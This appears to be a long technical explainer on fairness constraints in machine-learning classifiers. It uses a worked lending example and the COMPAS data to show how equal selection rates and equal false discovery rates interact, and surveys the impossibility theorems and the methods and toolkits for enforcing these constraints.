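| False positive rate and within-group error rate | Everyone |

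Police departments, like lenders, can calculate the hit rate from their ordinary records, but those records don't show what was in the cars they didn't search. Detention remains the exception because courts see only what released defendants do. ProPublica could calculate every rate for COMPAS because it studied risk labels rather than detentions and limited this analysis to people with at least two years of data on reoffending.

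Even an observed outcome can be recorded incorrectly. This is less of a concern for searches, because the car either contains contraband or doesn't before the search begins, and Gaebler and Goel think officers probably recorded their finds accurately. Arrests are less reliable because, as Corbett-Davies and Goel note, police often arrest black and white people at different rates for the same offence, especially for minor crimes such as drug use.

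Unequal policing can distort the FDR by making predictions look more accurate where policing is heavier. Suppose a tool flags 100 people in each of two neighbourhoods, and 50 in each commit another crime. If the police arrest 40 of the offenders in one neighbourhood and 30 in the other, the recorded FDRs are 60% and 70%, although the true FDR is 50% in both. Unequal policing could explain some of the difference between black and white defendants' FDRs in Broward County.

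A prediction can also change the outcome. Northpointe's practitioner guide, which ProPublica quotes, says that medium and high scores attract more interest from supervision agencies. If closer supervision leads to more arrests, a higher-risk label makes the predicted arrest more likely. If supervision or drug treatment prevents a crime, a prediction that was right when the tool made it counts as a false discovery. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that practitioners often respond to bias in arrest records by predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less distorted, but this does not remove the effect of supervision.

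## Can a classifier satisfy both constraints at once?

A classifier can select two groups at equal rates and have the same FDR in both, even when their base rates differ. Its refusals must then be wrong more often in the group with the higher base rate. The reason is an identity that connects four of the standard measures. A classifier either selects or passes over each person whose true outcome is positive, so:

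base rate = selection rate × precision + (1 − selection rate) × false omission rate

The first product is the share of the group that the classifier correctly selects, and the second is the share it wrongly rejects. In the lending example, the sum is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 25% = 58% for group A and 0.3 × 76.7% + 0.7 × 22.9% = 39% for group B.

Suppose that both groups have the same selection rate, *s*, and the same FDR, and therefore the same precision. The first product is then the same for both groups. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's and dividing by 1 − *s* leaves:

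gap in false omission rates = gap in base rates / (1 − *s*)

The gap in false omission rates is therefore larger than the gap in base rates, and it grows as the lender approves more people. With base rates 19 points apart, the false omission rates must differ by 27 points if the lender approves 30% of each group, and by 38 points if it approves half.

The within-group error rates must differ too. Both groups have the same share of false positives, so the difference comes entirely from false negatives and equals the gap in base rates. In the lending example, group A's error rate must be 19 points higher than group B's, whatever the selection rate.

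### Both constraints in the lending example

Suppose the lender keeps its decisions about group B, where it approves 300 people with an FDR of 23.3%, and now approves only 300 in group A. Approving the 300 applicants in group A with a score of 0.9 would give an FDR of only 10%, so the lender has to replace some of them with applicants who are less likely to repay. If it approves only people with scores of 0.7 or 0.9, it must take 200 with a score of 0.7 and only 100 with a score of 0.9, passing over 200 of its 300 best candidates in group A. Of the 300 it approves, 230 repay and 70 default, exactly as in group B.

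| Measure | Group A before | Group A after | Group B (unchanged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| False discovery rate | 20% | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| False omission rate | 25% | 50% | 22.9% |
| Within-group error rate | 22% | 42% | 23% |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 82.8% | 39.7% | 59.0% |

Other mixtures, such as 250 people with a score of 0.9 and 50 with a score of 0.1, would give the same FDR and the same number of mistakes. Changing the decisions about group B would not help either. *Maximal Fairness* (Defrance and De Bie, 2023) shows that equal selection rates and equal precision together force the groups to have equal shares of true positives and equal shares of false positives. Group B's unconstrained decisions already give the best balance of the two that its scores allow, and group A has to match it. The lender makes 650 mistakes instead of 450,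 and no rule that approves at least one person and satisfies both constraints exactly makes fewer.

Better scores would reduce the number of mistakes but could not close the gap between the groups. A lender that knew exactly who would repay could approve 390 people in each group with an FDR of zero. It would still have to refuse 190 people in group A who would have repaid, so the false omission rate would be 31% in group A and zero in the other group.

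The lender also has to use group membership. In the solution above, an applicant with a score of 0.9 is certain to get a loan in group B but has only a one-in-three chance in group A. No group-blind rule based on these scores satisfies both constraints unless it refuses everyone. A group-blind rule can equalise the selection rates only by approving enough people with low scores. Those people are more common in group B, so group B's FDR is then higher than group A's. The laws on separate cutoffs by race or sex would therefore be an obstacle to using this solution for jobs and loans.

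### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The well-known theorems on incompatible fairness criteria concern other combinations, so this solution does not contradict them. Two of those theorems grew out of the COMPAS dispute. Chouldechova's covers yes-or-no classifications, and *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) and *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) cover combinations that include equal selection rates. All four results assume that base rates differ.

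| Criteria required together | When they can all hold | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Equal FDRs, false positive rates and false negative rates | Only if the FDR is 0% or 100% | Chouldechova |
| Calibrated scores, with equal average scores among people with positive outcomes and among people with negative outcomes | Only if prediction is perfect | Kleinberg and colleagues |
| Equal selection rates, false positive rates and false negative rates | Only if selection is unrelated to the outcome | Bargh and colleagues |
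| Equal selection rates, FDRs and false omission rates | Never | Smola and Smola |

The exception in the first row follows from Chouldechova's identity for the false positive rate. It covers more than perfect prediction, the exception people often cite. A classifier with no false positives also qualifies if it misses the same share of positives in each group, even if that share is large. Chouldechova left demographic parity out of the analysis because it is hard to justify for predictions of reoffending, so the theorem does not show whether equal selection rates and equal FDRs can coexist.

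For the third row, Bargh and colleagues give the example of a bank that preselects mortgage applicants from two groups with base rates of 33% and 10%. In both groups, it selects 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not. The selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate are therefore equal across the groups, but the selection is no better than random, and the FDRs are 67% and 90%.

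The last row is closest to the two constraints and follows directly from the identity at the start. Selection rate, precision and false omission rate together determine the base rate, so groups that share all three must have the same base rate. This holds even for a perfect classifier, because it selects each group at its base rate.

Some of the confusion comes from how researchers group the criteria into three broad notions. Independence means the same distribution of scores in each group, separation means the same distribution across groups among people with the same outcome, and sufficiency means the same outcome rate in each group at each score. Smola and Smola prove that any two of these conflict when base rates differ, except that one pair can hold together if the scores are useless and another if they are perfect. For a yes-or-no classifier, independence means equal selection rates,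 but sufficiency requires both equal precision and equal false omission rates, so a theorem about sufficiency does not apply to equal precision alone.

Fairness surveys have sometimes missed the distinction between sufficiency and equal precision. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) starts from the theorem about sufficiency but concludes that demographic parity is compatible with equal precision only if base rates are equal or the model is useless. The lending example is a counterexample because its base rates differ (58% and 39%) and its precision of 76.7% is far better than chance in both groups. Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) use "predictive parity" to mean full sufficiency and correctly call it incompatible with demographic parity, but that claim is false if the term means equal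 precision.

del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2020), in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning*, get the binary case right. They show that both constraints can hold if the groups' true positive rates are in inverse proportion to their base rates, as they are in the example (39.7% and 59.0%). They add that such a classifier is of limited use when base rates are far apart, because it must miss most of the positives in one group.

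Defrance and De Bie examined seven common criteria for binary classifiers, each of which equalises one statistic, and found that all 21 pairs can hold together when base rates differ. Only five of the 35 sets of three can, and no set of four can. Their definition of "possible" is generous, however, because it requires only that the cells of the confusion matrix can vary over some range. It therefore admits the combination in the third row of the table, which a lottery satisfies.

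### How much does some slack help?

Allowing small gaps between the groups makes the two constraints easier to meet together. If the lender needs a disparate impact ratio of only 0.8, it can approve 375 people in group A and 300 in group B. Group A's error rate would be 38% instead of 42%, with the FDRs still equal.

Slack helps less if the false omission rates must also be close. Subtracting one group's identity from the other's shows that if selection rates, precision and false omission rates each differ by at most ε, base rates can differ by at most 2ε. In the lending example, base rates are 19 points apart, so at least one of the three measures must differ by at least 9.5 points. For COMPAS, where rearrest rates were 12 points apart, at least one must differ by at least six points.

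In the approximate version of Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, a score that nearly meets their three conditions must predict almost perfectly, or the base rates must be nearly equal. The theorem does not specify how close these must be, and a tolerance that seems small in practice can be enough to make the conditions compatible. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell and Bynum (2023) report that many models can approximately equalise precision, false positive rates and false negative rates when the difference in base rates is moderate.

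Chouldechova's identity suggests one way this can happen. With base rates of 51% and 39% and everything else equal, the false positive rate in the first group must be 1.63 times the rate in the second. If the second group's rate is 5%, the first group's is about 8%, which passes a five-point limit on differences but would fail most limits on ratios.

A learner may not be able to find such models. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) object that the argument assumes classifiers can label the test cases in any way. Their method adjusts the predictions of a trained model. They tested it on the COMPAS data and on ACSIncome, a census data set for predicting income, aiming for gaps of at most five points in selection rates, precision, false positive rates and true positive rates. The average gaps were between three and seven points,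 and accuracy fell by seven points on COMPAS and ten on ACSIncome.

As the identity implies, the inequality reappeared in the false omission rates, which the method did not constrain. The gap in these rates rose from 3 to 15 points on COMPAS and from 8 to 23 points on ACSIncome. An idealised version that used the test outcomes to choose its decisions had gaps of 16 and 23 points, so the increase was not due to a defect in the method.

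Jiang and Dobriban then tried to limit the gap in false omission rates as well, but with a five-point tolerance they often found no solution. When they raised the tolerance to ten points and dropped the limits on selection rates and false positive rates, the selection-rate gap on ACSIncome doubled from 24 to 48 points. The identity explains the direction of this change. If precision and false omission rates are equal across groups, the gap in selection rates equals the gap in base rates divided by the difference between precision and the false omission rate. That difference is less than one for any imperfect classifier, so selection rates must differ by more than base rates do, and the gap widens as the classifier gets weaker.

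In *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, Benger and Ligett prove that partial versions of separation and sufficiency trade off along a smooth curve if each person's group can be determined from the data. If group membership can be only partly determined, even sufficiency alone may be impossible. This is another disadvantage of group-blind rules, which may be unable to correct for a difference in risk between people who look identical in the data.

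### Choosing which differences to keep

Plečko and Bareinboim propose a compromise based on the legal idea of business necessity. They divide the association between group and outcome into causal pathways, such as a direct effect of sex on pay and an indirect effect through education. A pathway justified by business necessity must have the same effect on the prediction as on the real outcome, and every other pathway must have no effect on the prediction. This leads to demographic parity if no pathway is justified and to sufficiency if all of them are. Most real cases would fall somewhere between.

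Unlike a numerical tolerance, this approach gives a reason for departing from either criterion. But it requires a causal model with no hidden common causes, and people must still agree on which pathways are justified. For example, an employer and a rejected applicant could accept the same model but disagree about whether the pathway through education is justified.

### If people respond to the classifier

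All the theorems in the table take base rates as given. But people may change their behaviour because of how a classifier will treat them, and if the base rates become equal, the conflict disappears. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) design a two-stage system to equalise base rates. It first randomises some decisions so that both groups have the same false positive and true positive rates. It then adjusts the stakes, the rewards or penalties attached to each decision, until both groups comply at the same rate.

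Under fairly mild conditions, the two groups end up with identical confusion matrices. Penn and Patty focus on precision and the two error rates, but identical matrices also mean equal selection rates, so the system would satisfy both constraints considered here. They prove mathematically that such a system exists, but offer no data on how strongly real people respond. The result also depends on people changing the outcome itself, for instance by repaying more reliably. If they only learn to look better on an application form, base rates stay the same and the constraints still conflict.

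The system may also have to treat groups differently by attaching different stakes to the same decision. For example, a lender might have to offer group B better terms than group A to raise group B's repayment rate to 58%. Penn and Patty find that equal stakes are sometimes compatible with equal precision and equal error rates, but not in general. They contrast their approach with work by Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in which a policy gradually steers the population until the groups respond alike. Such a policy would avoid permanently different stakes only if the underlying inequalities can fade, and Penn and Patty assume that some will persist.

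## How is a disparate impact constraint enforced in learning?

A learning algorithm normally searches for the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes. Under a disparate impact constraint, it searches only among classifiers whose selection rates across groups are close enough, meaning either that their ratio is at least τ or that their difference is at most ε.

Requiring the ratio of the lowest rate to the highest to be at least τ is equivalent to requiring lowest rate − τ × highest rate ≥ 0, which is linear in the classifier's decisions, as the difference between the rates is. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, show that a ratio constraint is also equivalent to a limit on a weighted error rate, a familiar quantity in machine learning.

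Designers can enforce the constraint by changing the training data (pre-processing), the training procedure (in-processing), or the decisions of a trained model (post-processing). All the methods below require the group membership of each training example, even those that produce a group-blind rule. They are easiest to compare once we know the best rule that any of them could produce.

### The best group-aware rule

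Suppose a wrong approval costs *c* and a wrong refusal costs 1 − *c*. Approving an applicant who will repay with probability *p* then saves *p* − *c* on average compared with refusing, so an unconstrained lender approves everyone whose *p* exceeds *c*. In the lending example, *c* is 0.5.

Now suppose that the lender must narrow the gap between group A's selection rate and group B's, which is lower. One more approval in group A widens the gap by 1 divided by the size of group A. One more approval in group B narrows it by 1 divided by the size of group B. If *t* is the price the lender puts on the gap, and group sizes are shares of all applicants, an approval is worthwhile when:

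- in group A, *p* > *c* + *t* / (share of A);
- in group B, *p* > *c* − *t* / (share of B).

*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) proves that this rule has the lowest possible expected cost for the gap it produces. The proof adapts the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about the most powerful statistical tests. The lender should use the smallest *t* that brings the gap within the limit, or zero if the gap is already small enough. With a ratio constraint, the shift in group A is also multiplied by τ.

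Each group in the example makes up half of the applicants. A penalty of 0.075 gives thresholds of 0.65 for group A and 0.35 for group B. The lender still approves 600 people in group A, and it now also approves the 300 people in group B with a score of 0.4, which brings group B's total to 600. Mistakes rise from 450 to 510 because approving people with a score of 0.4 is wrong 60% of the time, while refusing them is wrong 40% of the time.

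The smaller group gets the larger shift, because changing a few decisions there changes its selection rate a lot. If group A had 9,000 applicants and group B had 1,000, with the same mix of scores, the lender would again equalise the rates by approving more people in group B. If the sizes were reversed, the lender would do better to refuse everyone in group A with a score of 0.7, lowering that group's selection rate to 30%.

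Some applicants may score exactly at a threshold. To reach a ratio of 0.8, the lender needs only 480 approvals in group B, so it must choose 180 of the 300 applicants who have a score of 0.4. The lender's data don't distinguish these 300 applicants, so it has to choose by lottery. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) includes such lotteries in its general solution. Lotteries are unnecessary when scores vary continuously.

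Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban also prove that, under a limit on the difference in rates, each further percentage point cut from the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. The loss is usually largest for the last few points, but in the example it stays at two mistakes per point because all the extra approvals go to people with the same score.

### The best group-blind rule

A lender that cannot use group membership when it makes decisions can still use what an applicant's features suggest about it. The best threshold then shifts by the average of the two group shifts, weighted by the probability that a person with those features belongs to each group:

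*p* > *c* + *t* × (probability of A / share of A − probability of B / share of B)

Menon and Williamson derived a rule that sets a higher threshold for people who probably belong to the favoured group. In the lending example, if the lender knows only each applicant's score, a weight of 0.45 on the constraint equalises the selection rates.

| Score | Share of applicants in group A | Threshold | Decision |
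|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 75% | 0.95 | Refuse |
| 0.7 | 60% | 0.68 | Approve |
| 0.4 | 40% | 0.32 | Approve |
| 0.1 | 33% | 0.20 | Refuse |

The lender approves half of each group, but it refuses its best applicants because three-quarters of them belong to group A. It makes 870 mistakes, only 100 fewer than if it refused everyone. A ratio of 0.8 leads to fewer mistakes. The lender can reach it by approving everyone who scores above 0.1 and one in six of those who score 0.1, which gives selection rates of 83% and 67%.

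| Constraint | Mistakes, group-aware rule | Mistakes, group-blind rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | 450 |
| Ratio of at least 0.8 | 486 | 630 |
| Equal selection rates | 510 | 870 |

The example exaggerates the difference because the only feature that predicts a person's group is also the only one that predicts repayment. Menon and Williamson show that the accuracy lost to the constraint depends on how closely predictions of group membership align with predictions of repayment. A lender with more data could shift its thresholds using features that indicate group membership but barely help predict repayment. It is debatable whether this is fairer than using group membership openly, since the rule still treats people differently because of the group they seem to belong to.

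### Changing the training data

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, begin with the link between selection rates and how accurately someone can guess a person's group. Someone who saw only the lender's original decisions could guess that approved applicants belong to group A and refused ones to group B. That guess would be wrong for the 40% of group A whom the lender refuses and the 30% of group B whom it approves. The average of these two figures, called the balanced error rate, is 35%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In general, the balanced error rate is (1 − g)/2, where g is the gap in selection rates.

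The link can also be used to test a data set before training a classifier on it. If nobody can predict group membership well from the features, no classifier that uses only those features can select the groups at very different rates. For the four-fifths threshold, the critical balanced error rate is 1/2 − β/8, where β is the selection rate of the disadvantaged group. If β is 30%, this is 46.25%. If the best predictor of group membership has a higher balanced error rate than this, the ratio of selection rates must be above 0.8.

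The data in the lending example fail the test. Del Barrio and colleagues give the lowest possible balanced error rate as (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance, a measure of how far apart the two groups' features are. Here TV is 0.3, so the lowest rate is 35%. The lender's original rule therefore produces the widest gap that any group-blind rule could produce from these scores.

A data set can also pass the test because the auditor's predictor is too weak to find differences between the groups that a stronger classifier later detects. The test also becomes less effective as β approaches zero. Feldman and colleagues point out that an employer could exploit this by interviewing many people from the disadvantaged group without hiring them, which lowers β.

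If the data fail the test for disparate impact, Feldman and colleagues repair the features. They find each person's rank within their group and replace the person's value with the median of the values at that rank in all the groups. In their invented example, women's test scores have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and men's have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's mean, so both receive 625. The repair preserves the order within each group and leaves the recorded outcomes unchanged.

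The lender's applicants in group A with a score of 0.7 have the same ranks within their group as the applicants in group B with a score of 0.4, so the repair gives them all 0.55. A threshold of 0.5 then selects the top 60% of each group, as the best group-aware rule does.

The method is harder to apply to real data because it works only on features with a natural order and repairs each one separately. Two repaired features can still reveal a person's group in combination, for instance if they tend to rise together in one group and move in opposite directions in the other. The repair also requires knowing every new applicant's group, even though group is not an input to the classifier. For an employment test, ranking people within their own race in this way would closely resemble the race norming that Congress banned in 1991.

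If full repair loses too much accuracy, designers can move each value only part of the way toward its repaired value, but they have to find by trial how much repair gives the ratio they want. Del Barrio and colleagues give an upper limit on the accuracy lost, based on how far the repair moves the data. The limit holds if the probability of a positive outcome changes smoothly with the features.

Another approach, reweighing, leaves the features unchanged and gives some training examples more weight, so that group and outcome are unrelated in the weighted data. In the lending example, each repaid loan in group B counts 1.24 times and each default 0.84 times, which raises that group's base rate from 39% to 48.5%. Group A's falls to the same level.

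Equal base rates in the training data do not guarantee equal selection rates. After reweighing, a model that uses group membership as an input would raise an original score of 0.4 in group B to 0.495, just below the threshold. It would still approve everyone in group A with an original score of 0.7, so the selection rates would remain 60% and 30%. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) also found in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* that reweighing often left substantial disparities.

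Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban avoid this problem by choosing weights that produce the right decisions. They multiply the number of positive examples in each group by one minus that group's best threshold, and the number of negative examples by the threshold. For group B, with a threshold of 0.35, the factors are 0.65 and 0.35, and an original score of 0.4 becomes 0.55. They do not know the best threshold in advance, so they resample the data and retrain the model until the gap is small enough. The finished model takes each applicant's group as an input.

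### Changing the training procedure

Most training algorithms improve a model through many small adjustments to its parameters. Selection rates are a poor guide for these adjustments because they stay the same until someone crosses the decision boundary, and then they jump. *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017) uses a smoother substitute. It limits the covariance between group membership and each person's distance from the boundary, which is positive on the approval side and negative on the other. With two groups, this limits the difference between the groups' average distances.

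For linear models, the substitute is convex, so an algorithm can reliably find the best solution. The method needs group membership only during training. It can instead minimize the covariance while keeping the training loss within a set margin, such as 5%, of its lowest value. Zafar and colleagues designed this version for employers who can defend some disparity as a business necessity. Another variant aims to keep approving people whom the unconstrained model would have approved.

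A limit on covariance can fail because two groups can have the same average signed distance from the boundary but very different selection rates. Suppose that 90% of one group are one unit above the boundary and the rest are nine units below it, while the other group is split evenly between one unit above and one unit below. Both averages are zero, so the covariance is zero, but the selection rates are 90% and 50%. Designers therefore have to check the actual ratio of selection rates after training and tighten the limit if necessary, although even a covariance of zero may not be enough.

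Agarwal and colleagues constrain the selection rates directly. Their method adds a penalty for each approval in the group with the higher selection rate and a reward for each approval in the other group. A standard learning algorithm trains the most accurate classifier it can given these penalties and rewards. The method measures the classifier's selection rates, adjusts the penalties and rewards to counter any remaining gap, and trains again.

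The adjustments to the loss for approvals act as weights on the training examples. Suppose that each mistake has a loss of 1, and that each approval adds 0.3 to the loss in group A and subtracts 0.3 in group B. For an applicant in group B who will repay, refusal has a loss of 1 and approval has a loss of -0.3, so the example's weight is the difference, 1.3. For one who will default, approval has a loss of 0.7 and refusal has none, so the weight is 0.7. A model that uses group membership as an input should then approve people in group B with scores above 0.35. The same calculation gives 0.65 for group A, and these are the thresholds of the best group-aware rule. A model without group membership as an input is trained toward the best group-blind rule instead.

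Sometimes no single classifier meets the constraint without an unacceptable loss of accuracy, so the method keeps the classifiers from every round and picks one at random for each decision. Two identical applicants may then receive different answers, and a rejected applicant might succeed by applying again. Designers who want a single classifier can train one at each of many penalty weights and choose among them. There is only one weight to vary with two groups, but there are three with four groups, which Agarwal and colleagues considered too much computation to search.

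If the learning algorithm solves each weighted problem well, the result is close to the most accurate randomised classifier, among models of the chosen type, that satisfies the constraint. For most types, the error in each group's selection rate shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples from that group. A group with 100 examples therefore has about ten times the margin of error of a group with 10,000.

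*Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (Yaghini, Menart and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to private data. It trains models under differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the result. The algorithm updates the model and the constraints' penalty weights together, and adds random noise to the totals used to calculate each group's selection rate. The designer sets the largest permitted gap directly. In one test, the method handled 18 subgroup constraints.

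Yaghini and colleagues make the selection rates smooth by adding up predicted probabilities instead of counting the people selected. This is another imperfect substitute. If everyone in one group has a predicted probability of 0.6, while 60% of another group have a probability of 1 and the rest have 0, the smoothed rates are equal, but a threshold of 0.5 would select all of the first group and 60% of the second. The algorithm has a setting that reduces this discrepancy by pushing predictions towards 0 or 1.

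### Adjusting a trained model

The simplest method keeps the trained model and sets a separate threshold for each group. With two groups, the designer can use the formula for the best group-aware rule and search for the right value of *t*. The search is quick because the gap never widens in group A's favour as *t* rises and the model doesn't need retraining. Jiang and Dobriban's 2025 method is also of this type.

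Setting a separate threshold for each group can bring selection rates in the data used to set them as close as tied scores allow, and a lottery among tied applicants can remove any remaining gap. The thresholds give the best accuracy only if the model's probabilities are correct. If the model overestimates risk in group B, for example, the thresholds can still equalise selection rates but may cause more mistakes than necessary. The lender also needs to know each applicant's group and be allowed to use it, and US law generally prohibits basing hiring and credit decisions on race or sex.

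A group-blind version requires two models, one that predicts the outcome and another that predicts group membership. Menon and Williamson combine them using the formula for the best group-blind rule, and the designer can change the weight on the disparate impact constraint without retraining either model. The result depends on both models producing accurate probabilities.

### Toolkits and new data

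Three open-source toolkits offer many of these methods. IBM's AIF360 has the widest choice, including Feldman and colleagues' repair. Its implementation of that repair accepts only binary group attributes, according to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of fact sheets on such methods. Fairlearn mainly offers Agarwal and colleagues' method and group thresholds. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses only group thresholds but lets designers choose almost any measure of accuracy or fairness. If the lender doesn't have group membership when making a decision, OxonFair predicts it and sets a threshold for each predicted group.

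OxonFair tries every combination of thresholds, so its running time grows rapidly with the number of groups. When Delaney and colleagues enforced demographic parity on census income data, the search took 0.04 seconds for two groups, 0.79 seconds for four and 43 seconds for five. Fairlearn's version of Agarwal and colleagues' method took 20 to 47 seconds.

The toolkits also differ in the data they use to enforce a constraint. Delaney and colleagues used Fairlearn to train a decision tree that would approve the same share of actual positives in each group. The tree memorised its training data, so it had no gap between groups there, but on new data the gap was 8.8 points. OxonFair sets its thresholds on validation data, which the model did not see in training, and its gap on new data was 1.1 points.

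This failure is less likely with selection rates. A model that memorises its training data classifies every positive example correctly, so a constraint on true positives has no effect. Its selection rates match the base rates, however, so any difference in base rates between the groups still shows up. The model may still meet a selection-rate constraint by changing decisions about training examples in ways that do not carry over to new applicants, so validation data are useful here too.

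A classifier that met the constraint in testing can also violate it later by chance. If its true ratio is exactly 0.8, the ratio will fall below 0.8 in about half of new samples, so a designer who must stay above that level should aim for a higher ratio. A lender can check the ratio as soon as it has made its decisions and reset the thresholds if the mix of applicants has changed.

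## How is a false discovery rate constraint enforced in learning?

A learning algorithm can limit selection rates by adding a fixed penalty for each approval, because each additional approval changes a group's selection rate by the same amount. A fixed penalty does not work for the false discovery rate (FDR), the share of approved applicants who default, because the effect of an approval depends on who else is approved. For example, approving an applicant with a 30% chance of defaulting raises a group's FDR if it is below 30% and lowers it if it is above 30%.

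Celis and colleagues define this kind of measure precisely. Take some fixed sets of people, such as everyone in group A or everyone in group A who would default, and the classifier's selection rate in each set. A measure is linear if it is a weighted sum of these rates, possibly plus a constant, and linear-fractional if it is one such sum divided by another. The sets and weights must not depend on the classifier. For the lender, the FDR in each group is:

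FDR = share who would default × selection rate among those who would default / selection rate of the whole group

For group A, this gives 0.42 × 28.6% / 60% = 20%. The numerator and denominator are both linear, but their ratio is not, so requiring equal FDRs is not a convex constraint. Two rules can each satisfy it while a mixture of them does not. For example, a rule that approves only applicants with a score of 0.9 has an FDR of 10% in both groups, and a rule that approves only those with a score of 0.7 has an FDR of 30% in both. If the lender tosses a coin for each applicant to decide which rule to use, the FDR is 20% in group A but 23.3% in group B, where twice as many applicants have a score of 0.7 as have 0.9. Equal selection rates are different, because if two rules each select both groups at the same rate, any mixture of them does too.

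Agarwal and colleagues' method handles selection rates well but does not cover the FDR, because it attaches penalties to sets of people defined independently of the classifier, whereas the FDR concerns the people the classifier selects. *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017) lists unequal FDRs among the kinds of unfairness a designer might want to remove, but leaves removing them to future work because it is computationally difficult.

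### The meta-algorithm

Celis and colleagues get around the problem by guessing the answer. If the lender knew roughly what FDR both groups should end up with, the constraint would be linear. Suppose that a group's FDR must be at most 22%. Multiplying both sides by the number of approvals gives:

false positives − 0.22 × approvals ≤ 0

Each approval now adds a fixed amount to the left-hand side, namely the applicant's chance of defaulting minus 0.22. An applicant with a score of 0.9 adds −0.12 and one with 0.7 adds 0.08. The lender's 300 approvals in group B add up to −12 + 16 = 4, which is too much. Refusing 50 of the applicants with a score of 0.7 brings the total to zero.

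The lender doesn't know the right FDR in advance, so the algorithm tries them all:

1. Estimate the probability of each outcome, and of membership in each group, from the training data.
2. Cut the possible FDR values into intervals. If the ratio of FDRs must be at least τ, interval number *i* runs from (*i* − 1)ε to *i*ε/τ, where ε is a small tolerance.
3. For each interval, find the most accurate classifier that keeps every group's FDR inside it. After multiplying out the denominator, this means two linear constraints per group, one for each end of the interval.
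4. Keep the classifier with the fewest estimated mistakes.

With τ = 0.8 and ε = 0.01 there are 80 intervals, the first from 0% to 1.25% and the last from 79% to 100%. They overlap so that the search cannot miss an acceptable classifier. If the lowest FDR is between (*i* − 1)ε and *i*ε, and the ratio is at least τ, then the highest FDR is at most *i*ε/τ, so both are in interval *i*. However, the intervals also allow the lowest FDR to fall short of τ times the highest by up to ε.

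If the lender wants equal FDRs (τ = 1), each interval is one percentage point wide. The table compares the best solution in each of the five intervals from 20% to 25% with the lender's original decisions, which lead to 450 mistakes.

| Interval for both FDRs | Change in group A | Change in group B | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–21% | None | Refuse 78 with a score of 0.7 | 481 |
| 21–22% | Approve 15 with a score of 0.4 | Refuse 50 with a score of 0.7 | 473 |
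| 22–23% | Approve 32 with a score of 0.4 | Refuse 14 with a score of 0.7 | 462 |
| 23–24% | Approve 49 with a score of 0.4 | None | 460 |
| 24–25% | Approve 67 with a score of 0.4 | Approve 6 with a score of 0.4 | 464 |

The lender does best by keeping its decisions for group B unchanged and raising group A's FDR. It has to raise group A's FDR because the lower end of the interval requires at least 23% of its approvals in that group to be wrong.

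Within each interval, the algorithm finds the best classifier through Lagrange multipliers, which act as prices on the constraints. Let *l* and *u* be the ends of the interval, and let ν and ζ be their prices in a particular group. A group-aware rule then approves an applicant with score *p* if:

*p* − 0.5 + ν × (1 − *p* − *l*) − ζ × (1 − *p* − *u*) > 0

If both multipliers are zero, the rule is the ordinary threshold of 0.5. When the false discovery rate must lie between 23% and 24%, only the lower limit for group A has a nonzero multiplier. At ν = 0.27, a group A applicant with a score of 0.4 is on the borderline, so the lender chooses 49 of the 200 applicants with that score by lottery. If ν is above 1, which can happen when one group is much better qualified than the other, the rule prefers lower scores to higher ones. A group-blind rule combines the groups' corrections in the same way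 as under a selection-rate constraint.

Celis and colleagues prove that the best Lagrange multipliers minimise a convex function. An algorithm can therefore start with every multiplier at zero and adjust them after each randomly drawn example, without the risk of settling on a solution that is only locally best. With ε = 0.01, the method requires solving up to 100 such problems for one constraint and up to about 10,000 for two constraints on different measures.

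Multiplying out the denominator lets a rule that approves nobody in group B meet both of that group's constraints, because both sides of each constraint are then zero, even though the group's FDR is undefined. Jiang and Dobriban prevent this in their method by requiring a minimum number of selections in every group. Anyone using the meta-algorithm should at least check the resulting rule's selection rates.

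### Results and the probability model

The algorithm's guarantees are exact only if the designer knows the true probabilities. In their experiments, Celis and colleagues estimated them with Gaussian Naive Bayes, a crude model that assumes the features are independent and normally distributed within each class. They tested the algorithm on the Adult data set, which records whether each of 45,222 people earned more than $50,000 a year. The groups were women and men, and the results are averages over five random splits into training and test data.

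| Constraint | Accuracy | Selection-rate ratio | FDR ratio | Approximate FDRs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 27% and 32% |
| Selection rates | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 34% and 74% |
| FDRs | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.85 | 28% and 33% |
| Both | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 61% and 87% |

On the Adult data, the FDR constraint had almost no effect because the unconstrained classifier already had an FDR ratio above 0.8, as Celis and colleagues acknowledge. A rival method that constrained false positive rates also reached an FDR ratio of 0.80, with slightly higher accuracy, so these data are a weak test of the algorithm. The constraint on selection rates, however, made the FDRs much less equal.

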